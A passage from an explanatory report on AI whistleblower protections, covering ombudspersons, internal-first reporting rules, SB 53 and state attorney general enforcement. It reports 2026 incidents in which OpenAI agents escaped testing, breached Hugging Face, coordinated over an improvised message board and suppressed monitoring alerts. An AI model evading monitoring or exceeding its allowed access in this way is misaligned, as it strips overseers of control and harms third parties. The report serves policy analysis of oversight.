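| 2019/20 | 16,199 |
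| 2020/21 | 20,388 |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 |
| 2025/26, first half only | 18,113 |

Health workers use the service. Only 12% of the cases in the first half of 2025/26 were anonymous, which suggests that many people will give their name to someone they trust. But the growth partly reflects the spread of guardians to more organizations, and the number of cases does not measure whether patients became safer. Only 17% of the recent cases involved patient safety or quality of care, while 42% involved colleagues' inappropriate attitudes and behavior, the most common subject.

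The NHS Staff Survey is a better test of whether guardians have changed the workplace, because it includes people who never visit one. In 2025, its score for speaking up fell to a five-year low. About 71% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organization would address them. For concerns of any kind, 62% felt safe and 48% were confident. The survey cannot show whether staff would have felt worse without guardians, but a national network of them was not enough to make most staff confident that their organization would address any concern they raised.

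### Do guardians prevent reprisals?

Guardians recorded signs of reprisals in 2.6% of cases in the first half of 2025/26. The real figure may be higher, because guardians can record only what they learn, and workers gave feedback in fewer than a third of cases. Jones, Maben and colleagues (2022) interviewed 87 guardians for *Implementation of ‘Freedom to Speak Up Guardians’*, and 68% of them said workers suffered for speaking up. In official figures from around the same time, guardians recorded reprisals in only 5% of cases.

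Jones and colleagues call this a notable discrepancy, but the two figures measure different things. A guardian who had seen one reprisal in a hundred cases would truthfully answer yes, but report a rate of 1% in the official statistics. The interviews are more useful for showing how reprisals happen. In one case, a worker left their email open, and someone printed the worker's messages to the guardian and gave them to the person the complaint was about, who confronted the worker. In another, a senior person found out who had spoken up, and the department ostracized the worker.

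Guardians could sometimes repair the damage. The guardian in the second case worked with a director to find the worker a job elsewhere in the organization. Another guardian told a manager that changes to a worker's time off "bordered on victimisation", and the manager agreed to reverse them. Neither guardian could give orders, but each had access to people who could. An ombudsperson in an AI company would need the same access.

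They would also need enough time. Some guardians worked full-time, while others fitted the role around another job, and many told the researchers that they were too busy to respond properly or learn from the cases. Jones and colleagues recommend full-time employment, a budget and a workspace as a minimum. They also warn that the role varied so much between trusts that comparisons of guardians' effectiveness would mean little unless they accounted for the differences.

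### Who supports the guardian?

A guardian usually works for the organization whose failings they hear about. Until 2026, the National Guardian's Office trained guardians, gave them confidential advice and reviewed how well health organizations handled concerns. Workers could also report to the office directly, because Britain's whistleblowing law listed it as a "prescribed person", an outside recipient for protected disclosures.

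This office was not fully independent either. Its money came from NHS England, which oversees the health service, and from the Care Quality Commission, which inspects it. The consultancy James and West notes that the office was legally part of the Commission, so people questioned whether it could freely challenge the bodies above it.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), led by Penny Dash, recommended dividing the office's work between NHS England and local health organizations. The office closed on June 30, 2026. The standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires guardians, but each organization is now responsible for training and supporting its own. According to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, inspectors will check the arrangements in trusts. The public register of guardians has closed, the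 office's separate reviews have ended, and national data collection from family doctors' practices and private providers has paused for the year.

In April 2026, HSJ (2026), a health-service trade journal, reported that experts had warned the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. Jeremy Hunt, the former health secretary, had already reported worries about abolishing the office. During NHS England's consultation, some people welcomed the authority it would bring to the work, while others feared guardians would hesitate to confide in a regulator. NHS England has promised to keep its advice to guardians separate from its work receiving whistleblowers' reports. It is too early to know whether this will be enough.

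### Two possible designs for AI

An AI company could appoint its own ombudsperson. Because the ombudsperson would work inside the company, the tester could probably show them confidential transcripts without breaching a confidentiality agreement. The ombudsperson would also know whom to approach about a release. But the company would pay them, and they might not understand the transcripts. They would need a way to consult technical staff without revealing who had raised the concern. If leaders ignored them, they would have no equivalent of the National Guardian's Office to turn to.

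Several companies could instead pay for one ombudsperson for the whole industry. The Right to Warn letter calls for something similar, an independent organization with relevant expertise, but one that would receive reports rather than just give advice. A shared office could afford technical specialists, and no single company could dismiss its head. It could also tell all the companies about a common problem without revealing which one the warning came from.

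A shared ombudsperson could help with what GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, calls the "first-mover" problem, in which people wait for a colleague to come forward first. If three employees separately described the same danger, the ombudsperson could ask each for permission to put them in touch. An ombudsperson inside one company could do this too, but would not see patterns across companies.

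Secrecy is a harder problem for a shared office. The companies would have to agree in advance to let employees show it confidential material. Without that agreement, an employee would risk a lawsuit, because the federal trade-secret immunity would not cover disclosures to a private ombudsperson who is neither a government official nor a lawyer. The office would also need money that its funders could not withdraw after an embarrassing case. Even an established body can disappear when those above it reorganize, as the end of the National Guardian's Office shows.

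### Third Opinion

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) built *Third Opinion*, a service that lets people who work on advanced AI put anonymous questions to independent experts. It helps them judge whether something is a cause for concern, and avoids the secrecy problem by asking them not to share secrets. It is not an ombudsperson, because it does not mediate or speak to the company.

The employee first writes a question that reveals nothing confidential and does not identify them or their employer. They submit it through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and receive login details for an anonymous account. AIWI's staff help them refine the question, sometimes in a voice call without names or video. The staff also find experts with no significant ties to the employer, who agree to keep the exchange confidential before they see the question. AIWI passes the experts'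 answers to the employee, who can ask follow-up questions, and deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI illustrates this with a fictional employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its model evaluations. Tom wonders whether this is a problem or he is overreacting. He first asks whether his lab should publish the evaluations. AIWI helps him ask instead what should determine whether a lab publishes such results and what other leading labs have done. The experts can answer these questions from public information, and Tom can compare their answers with what he knows about his company.

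The bioweapon tester would find the service less useful. They could ask how much help a model must give with a dangerous laboratory procedure before its developer should delay the release. But they could not show the experts the transcripts, so nobody would check whether the tester had misread them. A more specific question would get a more useful answer but would be more likely to identify the tester. Answers can take several weeks, although AIWI says it can try to work faster in urgent cases. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

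If the tester needs someone to examine the evidence, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) can refer them to an organization that offers legal support, where privilege can cover confidential information. Its *Contact Hub* says these organizations can then bring in AIWI's experts for technical guidance. For the bioweapon memo, a referral would probably be better than an anonymous question, because the tester already has evidence and needs advice on how to use it.

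### Does a contact without power just absorb complaints?

A company could use an ombudsperson to make employees feel heard without changing anything. SB 53 makes this risk more serious because a conversation with an ombudsperson would probably not trigger the monthly updates and board briefings that follow a report through the anonymous channel. If an employee spoke only to the ombudsperson, the directors might know less than if the company had never appointed one.

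Workers can also leave when they raise concerns and get no response. One guardian told Jones and colleagues about workers who arrived "stressed and about to resign because they have already spoken up and nothing happens". A guardian who listens sympathetically but cannot get an answer from management may only delay these workers from resigning.

On the other hand, many people need advice before they need an investigator. Tom does not know whether his company has done anything wrong, and a formal report might expose him to suspicion over a practice that turns out to be reasonable. If the experts say the practice is worrying, he can make a better report. Their answers might also help him show that he had reasonable cause for his belief, as SB 53 requires, if he saves a copy before AIWI deletes the exchange. Some people would report nothing without this help. Another guardian often heard workers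 say that without someone to turn to, "I would have just left".

This is a good argument for offering advice to people with uncertain concerns, but not for sending everyone to an adviser first. The tester already has strong evidence and the release may be days away, so they should go to a lawyer or straight to a recipient who can act. The model law sensibly makes visits voluntary and never a required step in a formal process. An ombudsperson should also explain at the start that the conversation is not a report, and ask whether there is a deadline.

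A company that wants to know whether complaints go no further than its ombudsperson should look beyond visitor satisfaction. Of the 5,304 health workers who gave feedback on their guardians in the first half of 2025/26, 74% said they would speak up again. That is encouraging, but most people who brought cases gave no feedback, and the question does not measure whether anyone fixed the problem. An ombudsperson could count, without recording names, how many safety concerns reached someone with authority to act and how many received an answer before the release.

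## Should employees have to report inside the company first?

Under SB 53, the tester with the bioweapon memo can use the company's anonymous channel, write to the attorney general, or do both on the same day. Some other laws protect a report to an outside recipient only if the employee has first told the company or has a good reason for not doing so. This requirement is a form of *tiered escalation*. It is most dangerous for employees who have never heard of it, because they may lose protection by writing straight to a regulator.

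### Four rules, from strict to free

Lawmakers can require an internal report in every case, require it with exceptions, encourage it, or leave the choice to the employee.

| Rule | Example | What the law provides | Can the employee go straight to an authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | New York Labor Law 740, before 2022 | The employee had to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem | No |
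| Required, with exceptions | New York Labor Law 740, now | The employee must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, unless one of five exceptions applies | Only under an exception |
| Encouraged | EU Whistleblower Directive, articles 7 and 10 | Member states must encourage internal reporting, but employees may report directly to an authority | Yes |
| Free choice | SB 53 | Internal and external recipients appear in one list, in no required order | Yes |

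New York has tried both of the stricter rules. The older version of its law, which Thomson Reuters' *§ 740. Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021) lists as effective until January 25, 2022, made no exceptions. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *§ 740. Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, still makes employees give the employer "a reasonable opportunity to correct" a practice before they go to a public body. It excuses them from notifying the employer in five situations:

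1. There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
2. The employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
3. The practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
4. The employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone.
5. The employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the practice and will not correct it.

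New York's law is broad in other ways. It covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and its list of public bodies includes Congress and almost every kind of government agency. If the tester worked in New York, they could send the memo to many more recipients than SB 53 allows.

But the tester would first have to work out whether an exception applied. If the company plans to release the model next week, an attack that uses it might still be months away, so a court could decide either way on whether the danger is imminent. The fifth exception fits better, because an AI company usually learns about a dangerous capability from its own tests. If the head of safety has read the results and approved the release anyway, the company already knows about the capability. While managers are still discussing the results, it is harder to show that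 they will not act.

Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, thinks the exceptions make the notice requirement "superfluous". That is probably true for an employee with a good lawyer, who can usually find an exception that fits. An employee without a good lawyer may discover in court, after losing their job, that the judge doesn't think an exception applies. The law also doesn't specify how many days a "reasonable opportunity" lasts.

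The EU Whistleblower Directive does not require employees to report internally first. Article 7 requires member states to encourage internal reporting where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. Article 10 lets people go to an authority after an internal report or "by directly reporting through external reporting channels". Employees who go straight to an authority keep the same protection, although stricter conditions apply to going public.

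SB 53 goes slightly further toward letting employees choose where to report. It lists internal and external recipients, joined by "or", without ranking them. Its only encouragement to report internally is the requirement that large developers provide an internal channel.

### The man who told only his company

Lawmakers can also make the opposite mistake of protecting only people who report outside the company. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, a real estate company, from 2010 to 2014. According to court filings described by Carrier Management (2018), he told the company that his supervisor had hidden major cost overruns, eliminated internal controls and made unsubstantiated payments to friends. The company dismissed him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which forbids retaliation against whistleblowers.

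Two lower courts and the US solicitor general sided with Somers. The Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 in February 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Somers had not done this before he lost his job. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts could not drop Congress's requirement to "tell the SEC", according to Courthouse News.

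Somers had reported internally, as supporters of internal reporting want employees to do. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018) warned that the ruling could discourage others from trying to resolve complaints. Ginsburg acknowledged that her reading "undoubtedly shields fewer individuals from retaliation" than the alternative.

Employees in his position can still bring a claim under an older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if they complain to the Department of Labor in time, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*. But they lose the protection of Dodd-Frank, which could have let them go directly to court and win double back pay.

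SB 53 and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act both name recipients inside the company as well as outside it. An employee who reports only internally can therefore be protected, unlike Somers, who lost Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation because he had not reported to the SEC.

### The SEC's 120-day rule

The SEC also rewards internal reporting without requiring it. It pays people whose original information leads to a successful case, and *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts the total at more than $2.2 billion since 2012. Because the information must be new to the SEC, an employee who spends weeks talking to the company could lose the award to a colleague who goes to the SEC first.

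In 2011 the SEC dealt with this by letting employees who report internally first keep the date of that report. Suppose an accountant reports a fraud to the company's compliance team on March 1, and a colleague reports it to the SEC on April 1. If the accountant also goes to the SEC within 120 days, by June 29, the SEC treats the accountant's report as if it had arrived on March 1, before the colleague's. The SEC had first planned to allow 90 days, according to Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules*. When the SEC decides the size of an award, it also considers whether the whistleblower took part in the company's internal compliance program or hindered it, as the law firm Weil (2011) notes.

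The rule protects the accountant's place in line but not their job. If the company fires the accountant on March 20, before any report to the SEC, Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not apply. Seven years before the Somers ruling, Cooley's lawyers wrote that people who reported only internally would presumably lack the new protection, and that this could push employees toward the SEC.

Copying the 120-day rule into AI law would achieve little by itself, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill pays awards. But the principle that employees should lose nothing by reporting to the company first is still useful. Applying it means protecting employees as soon as they report internally and letting them go to an authority at any time.

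### Most whistleblowers already tell the company

According to the SEC's 2017 annual report on its whistleblower program, about 83% of award winners who were current or former employees had raised their concerns internally before they contacted the SEC, or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. In a 2011 survey of American workers by the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, only about 2% of those who reported misconduct told nobody inside the company.

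Neither figure is specific to AI companies. Award winners are also an unusual group, and the SEC's rules gave them a reason to report internally. But if the pattern is at all similar in AI, an internal-first requirement would change the behavior of only a small minority of whistleblowers, some of whom would have good reasons not to go to the company first.

### How the federal bill could require an internal report by accident

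The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not require employees to report inside the company before going to officials. The US Senate text protects reports to officials and reports to supervisors in separate paragraphs, and neither depends on the other. But the bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, rather than reports of the danger alone.

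Suppose the tester takes the memo straight to a federal agency and the company fires them. The company could argue that the report was not protected because nobody had told its managers about the danger, so they could not have failed to respond to it. If the managers did know, the company could say that they had started a review and that this was an appropriate response. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the next tester to report internally, wait for an answer and keep a copy. Employees would then be reporting internally first even though Congress did not require it.

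Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, so that the bill would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger from AI regardless of how the company had responded. They argue that the phrase makes whistleblowers prove both the danger and the poor response, that nobody knows what "appropriately" means, and that a company could use even a cosmetic response as a defense. Federal employees already have a similar protection without the phrase, and courts have interpreted that protection for three decades.

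The burden of proof may be lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest. The bill protects information about conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so the tester would only have to prove that it was reasonable to think the response was inadequate. Bullock and Arnold are much more positive about the clause because it would protect warnings about dangers that break no law. Both assessments can be right, since the clause is better than current federal law but would be better without the phrase.

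There is one good argument for keeping this part of the definition. A company that finds a dangerous capability and delays the release until it has fixed the problem has behaved well, and it might reasonably object if an employee sends the details to several agencies anyway. But a danger that the company has really removed is no longer substantial, so the rest of the definition already excludes most such cases.

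The phrase could also harm people who report internally, because the bill uses the same definition for their reports. Under a literal reading, the first employee to tell a manager about a danger is not reporting a failure to respond, since nobody has had time to respond. A court might well reject this reading, but the employee should not have to depend on that. Deleting the phrase would solve both problems. If Congress instead kept the phrase and added that employees need not report internally first, that change would not protect the first internal warning.

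### Why start inside the company?

The company can usually act fastest. A manager can stop a test or postpone a release within an hour, while an agency has to work out what a warning means and whether the company falls under its authority. Internal warnings sometimes succeed. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese-language account based largely on New York Times reporting.

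Colleagues may also know things the tester doesn't. Perhaps the transcripts came from a version of the model without its final safeguards, and another team has since blocked the dangerous procedure. Someone on that team could explain this in five minutes, while an agency might spend weeks finding it out, using technical staff it needs for other cases. If managers expect people to go to the government over every worrying result, they may also start showing results to fewer people, which would make real dangers harder to notice.

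Reporting internally can also keep dangerous details from spreading. A report might contain prompts that got the model past its safeguards, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If the company fixes the problem quickly, nobody outside may need to see the prompts.

This is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, as the federal bill does by protecting disclosures only to government officials and people inside the company. It is a weaker reason to require employees to report inside the company first, because a company's systems may be no more secure than the government's. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of part of the New York Times story, describes independent researchers who found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications.

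Voluntary internal reports have all these benefits too. A requirement matters only when the employee would otherwise not have reported to the company first, and those are the cases where an internal report is least likely to go well.

### Why going inside first can backfire

Managers learn from an internal report what an employee knows, and often who the employee is. Most evidence about an AI model consists of transcripts, logs and messages on the company's computers. If the managers are at fault, they can cut off the employee's access before any authority has asked for copies. Evidence can also disappear without bad intent, for example when a company routinely deletes old logs or replaces one version of a model with another. New York's exception for concealment helps only if the employee can predict that evidence will become unavailable and can later persuade a court that the prediction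 was reasonable.

Internal-first rules also work poorly with anonymous channels. To gain protection for a later report to an authority, an employee may have to prove that they reported internally. Someone who reported anonymously would have to reveal that they wrote the report, and would need to have kept the login details or other proof.

Employees can also make honest mistakes about whom to notify. New York counts only notice to a "supervisor", meaning someone who directs the employee's work or has managerial authority to correct the problem. A tester who confided in a respected scientist on another team might wrongly think they had told the company. If employees were free to choose where to report first, this mistake would not affect the protection of a report to an authority.

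### The warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees did what an internal-first rule would have required. Months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to Business Standard, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

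OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. According to 杨, he also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development to strengthen protections, and acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. OpenAI had left the employees' warnings out of an August reply to a member of Congress, according to a House letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

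Acting on the emails might not have prevented the breach, but the employees seem to have been worried about the right thing. Constantin reports that when OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company built those monitors knowing what had happened, so monitors built in the spring might have done worse.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who said that other employees had warned top leaders and the board about wider security concerns for years. The earliest warnings came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of the staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Another OpenAI spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security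 and that its recent actions showed the program working. In August 2026, after the breach, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one source.

These cases show that employees can take a concern to the top of a company without getting the change they want. But journalists are more likely to hear about warnings that a company ignored than about those that led to a quiet fix, so the cases can't establish how often internal reports fail.

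They also show how much the wording of an internal-first rule matters. Under New York's fifth exception, the two employees could probably have gone to a public body as soon as the executives replied, because the executives knew about the problem and had declined to fix it. Under the federal bill, OpenAI could have argued that the reply was itself an appropriate response. A rule with a fixed waiting period might have made them wait even after a clear refusal.

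### A 30-day or 90-day wait before a release

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has a waiting period, but lawmakers wanting to give companies a fair chance might add one. Thirty days would roughly match the monthly updates SB 53 requires. Ninety days would be close to the three months the EU Directive gives a company to tell an employee what it has done about a report, although the employee may go to an authority in the meantime.

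An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what such a wait could mean. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were using an improvised message board to move through its network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Suppose an employee had disagreed and reported internally that day.

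| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the internal report |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | The imagined employee reports internally | 0 |
| July 19 | OpenAI's agents break into the company's own systems | 22 |
| July 21 | Axios reports that an OpenAI model caused the Hugging Face breach | 24 |
| July 27 | A 30-day wait ends | 30 |
| September 3 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra | 68 |
| September 25 | A 90-day wait ends | 90 |

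With a 30-day wait, the employee could not have gone to an authority until after the breach. With a 90-day wait, they could not have gone until after the launch of GPT-6 Astra either, a model OpenAI described as "less monitorable", according to Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). To report outside the company before that launch, an employee would have had to report internally by early August with a 30-day wait, or by early June with a 90-day wait.

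An earlier report could have reached an authority before the July breach, but only under the 30-day wait. About a month before the alert, an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. Sabin quotes OpenAI's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An employee who reported those signals in late May could have gone to an authority in late June under the 30-day wait. A 90-day wait would have delayed them until late August, after the breach but before the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

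Letting employees choose where to report first might not have prevented the breach. An authority that received the report on June 27 would have had about three weeks to understand it, contact OpenAI and persuade the company to stop the test, and it might have had no power to order the company to stop. A mandatory wait before reporting outside the company would have left the authority no time to do any of this.

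Lawmakers could reduce the harm by ending the wait as soon as the company refuses to act or schedules a release. But these exceptions would cover most urgent cases, and employees would still need a lawyer to be sure one applied. If lawmakers instead encouraged internal reports and left the choice to the employee, most companies would have the same chance to fix the problem without that risk.

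## What can a state attorney general do with a report about AI risk?

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, who represents the state in court and investigates and sues companies that break state law. Most states, including California and New York, elect their attorney general. SB 53 lets the bioweapon tester send the memo directly to California's attorney general.

### From a warning letter to a prosecution

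The mildest tool is a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that a company can ignore if it is willing to face a lawsuit. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent one to xAI because its chatbot Grok was generating sexually explicit images of people without their consent. xAI announced new restrictions the same month. In February, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

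An investigative subpoena is stronger. It orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions, and the office can issue one before suing. A whistleblower's report is especially useful here because investigators have to know what to ask for. With the tester's memo, the office could ask for the results of a particular test and the messages in which managers approved the release, instead of demanding everything about model safety, which would likely lead to months of argument.

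If the office sues and wins, a judge can impose penalties and order the company to change its behavior. Many cases end earlier in a settlement, in which the company accepts terms to avoid a trial. A settlement may be the most useful outcome for AI safety because the company can agree to measures that no statute requires, such as outside audits of its tests.

Some attorneys general can also prosecute crimes. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In June, he also brought a civil suit. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of "suppressing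 internal safety warnings". Employees who gave any such warnings would be obvious witnesses.

California's attorney general has extra influence over OpenAI because the office supervises charities and a nonprofit foundation controls the company. Bonta's office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 and has told the company that the state has an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products.

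### What happens to the memo in California?

The tester can write to the attorney general's office or call its whistleblower hotline. The hotline serves workers in every industry, and the office does not appear to have a separate one for AI. Whoever answers may never have handled a report about an AI model, so the tester should say at the start that the report concerns a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

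The office's duty to refer hotline calls elsewhere works well for a complaint about unpaid wages, because it is obvious where to send it. Few authorities could do much with the bioweapon memo, so it may be best for the attorney general's own lawyers to keep it rather than refer it.

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist or rival company can't obtain a tester's memo by filing a request. But the exemption doesn't prevent the attorney general's office from using the memo in an investigation. To get the underlying test results, investigators may have to describe them precisely enough for managers to guess who wrote the memo. The tester may want to ask about this risk before the office contacts the company.

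Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties cover only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so one violation would cost a company at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that expects to earn billions from a model could afford to pay for several violations.

### Has the office hired its AI expert?

Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a note to law firm clients by Cease, Weaver and colleagues (November 2025). In February 2026, he told Reuters that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program. The office does not appear to have announced that it hired the expert, or said how many people work in the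 program.

California's SB 69 would have required the state attorney general's office to build an AI program. According to a fiscal analysis from the California Legislature, the office estimated that it would need 28 staff and $7 million a year, including outside consultants to advise and train the staff. The office said it could not carry out the bill without extra money. LegiScan's *CA SB69* shows that an Assembly committee held the bill in August 2025.

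The estimated 28 people would be fewer than one in 200 of the office's employees, who number more than 6,200 according to the news organization CalMatters. Those 28 people would also have much to do besides reading whistleblowers' reports, because the office helps enforce California's laws on chatbots, deepfakes and AI training data.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative surveyed employees at leading AI companies, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites the survey but does not say how many people answered, and Koch founded the group that ran it. The survey also came before California sued an AI company over how it tests its models, a lawsuit that might have changed some answers.

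Ganz and Koch hope that SB 53 will itself lead the attorney general's office to gain technical knowledge, because an office that receives a report about bioweapons has to learn what the report means. This could work over several years, but the first few people to report would take a serious risk to educate the office, and it might misjudge their evidence. An AI safety institute would start with more technical knowledge, though it usually could not sue anyone.

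### When the danger breaks no law

SB 53 would protect the tester from retaliation for the memo even if releasing the model broke no law. But as LawAI points out, the attorney general would then have no clear mandate to intervene, and so no obvious way to stop the release even if the tester was right about the danger.

The memo may still be the only way the office can learn about the danger. Ganz and Koch point out that a company must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but does not have to describe specific risks or update the assessment when it discovers new ones. SB 53 does not protect outside organizations that evaluate models. Lawmakers removed that protection late in the drafting, and a company can use a confidentiality agreement to stop its evaluators from speaking. The office could probably subpoena their findings, but only if somebody had told it to look for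 them.

SB 53 also leaves out some very large dangers. A covered employee can report that a model might carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own, but LawAI notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the same attack if a human directs the model, however much damage it might cause.

Even without a clear mandate, the attorney general may be able to act on a dangerous release, because such a release often involves a broken promise or a misleading statement, either of which can violate SB 53. California also has older laws that apply to every business. The table shows how the office might use each of them if it received the bioweapon memo.

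| Legal basis | What the office would have to show | How the memo could help | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework | The company did not follow its own published framework | Investigators could compare the test results with the framework's rules for release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, misleading statements | The company made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | It shows what the company knew when it made the statement | Up to $1 million per violation |
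| Unfair Competition Law | The company used an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | It shows that managers approved the release despite the results | $2,500 per violation, repayment of money and a change in practices |
| Public nuisance | The company interfered with rights that a community or many people share | It shows that the danger extends to the general public | An end to the nuisance |

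If the company's framework promises strong safeguards for any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the tester's transcripts show that a little coaxing gets past them, the office may have a violation to investigate. If the framework says only that senior managers will weigh the risks before a release, and they did, the case is much weaker. SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework, but they have a reason to keep it vague because a state lawyer can't easily enforce a promise to "consider" a danger.

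The two older laws are more flexible because they do not depend on what the company promised about AI, but it is less certain how courts would apply them. A judge might decide that releasing a risky model is unfair or a public nuisance, or might leave the question to lawmakers. California is now testing both laws in court.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while experimenting on models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment they could escape from.

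SB 53 might have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face breach. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either in this case. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The office can avoid arguing about these thresholds by using the older laws.

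Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines might matter less. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI organizations named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000. A judge could instead count every customer OpenAI had misled, which would make the total far larger.

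The investigation has already produced information the public did not have. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. An outside critic could not have forced the company to disclose this.

But Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction. The attorney general's office can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time.

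OpenAI disputes the attorney general's account, and no court has yet decided the matter. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general.

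The case has moved quickly for a lawsuit but slowly compared with AI development. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and Xinhua. The suit came 118 days after the disclosure, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. An attorney general can ask a judge for an emergency order much sooner, but would need strong evidence at the start. The tester's transcripts might provide it, if someone in the attorney general's office could explain them to the judge.

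### Did insiders help the investigation?

It is unclear whether OpenAI employees gave Bonta's office any evidence. Neither the complaint's introduction nor the accounts by Boone, Johnson and Xinhua mention a whistleblower report. The introduction quotes current and former employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but presents this as something they have "noted" rather than as evidence they gave to investigators.

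Some of Bonta's accusations, such as the claim that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, are the kind an insider might reveal. But the office could have learned much of this from OpenAI itself. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. If the office did have a confidential source, it would have good reason not to say so.

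Whatever happened in this case, an employee with access to the internal list could have told the office that there were more than 80 incidents, not the 27 counted publicly, and which ones were missing. California's older whistleblower law would probably protect any employee who had reasonable cause to think the public count was unlawfully misleading, so OpenAI's staff can still come forward.

### New York asks AI workers to report

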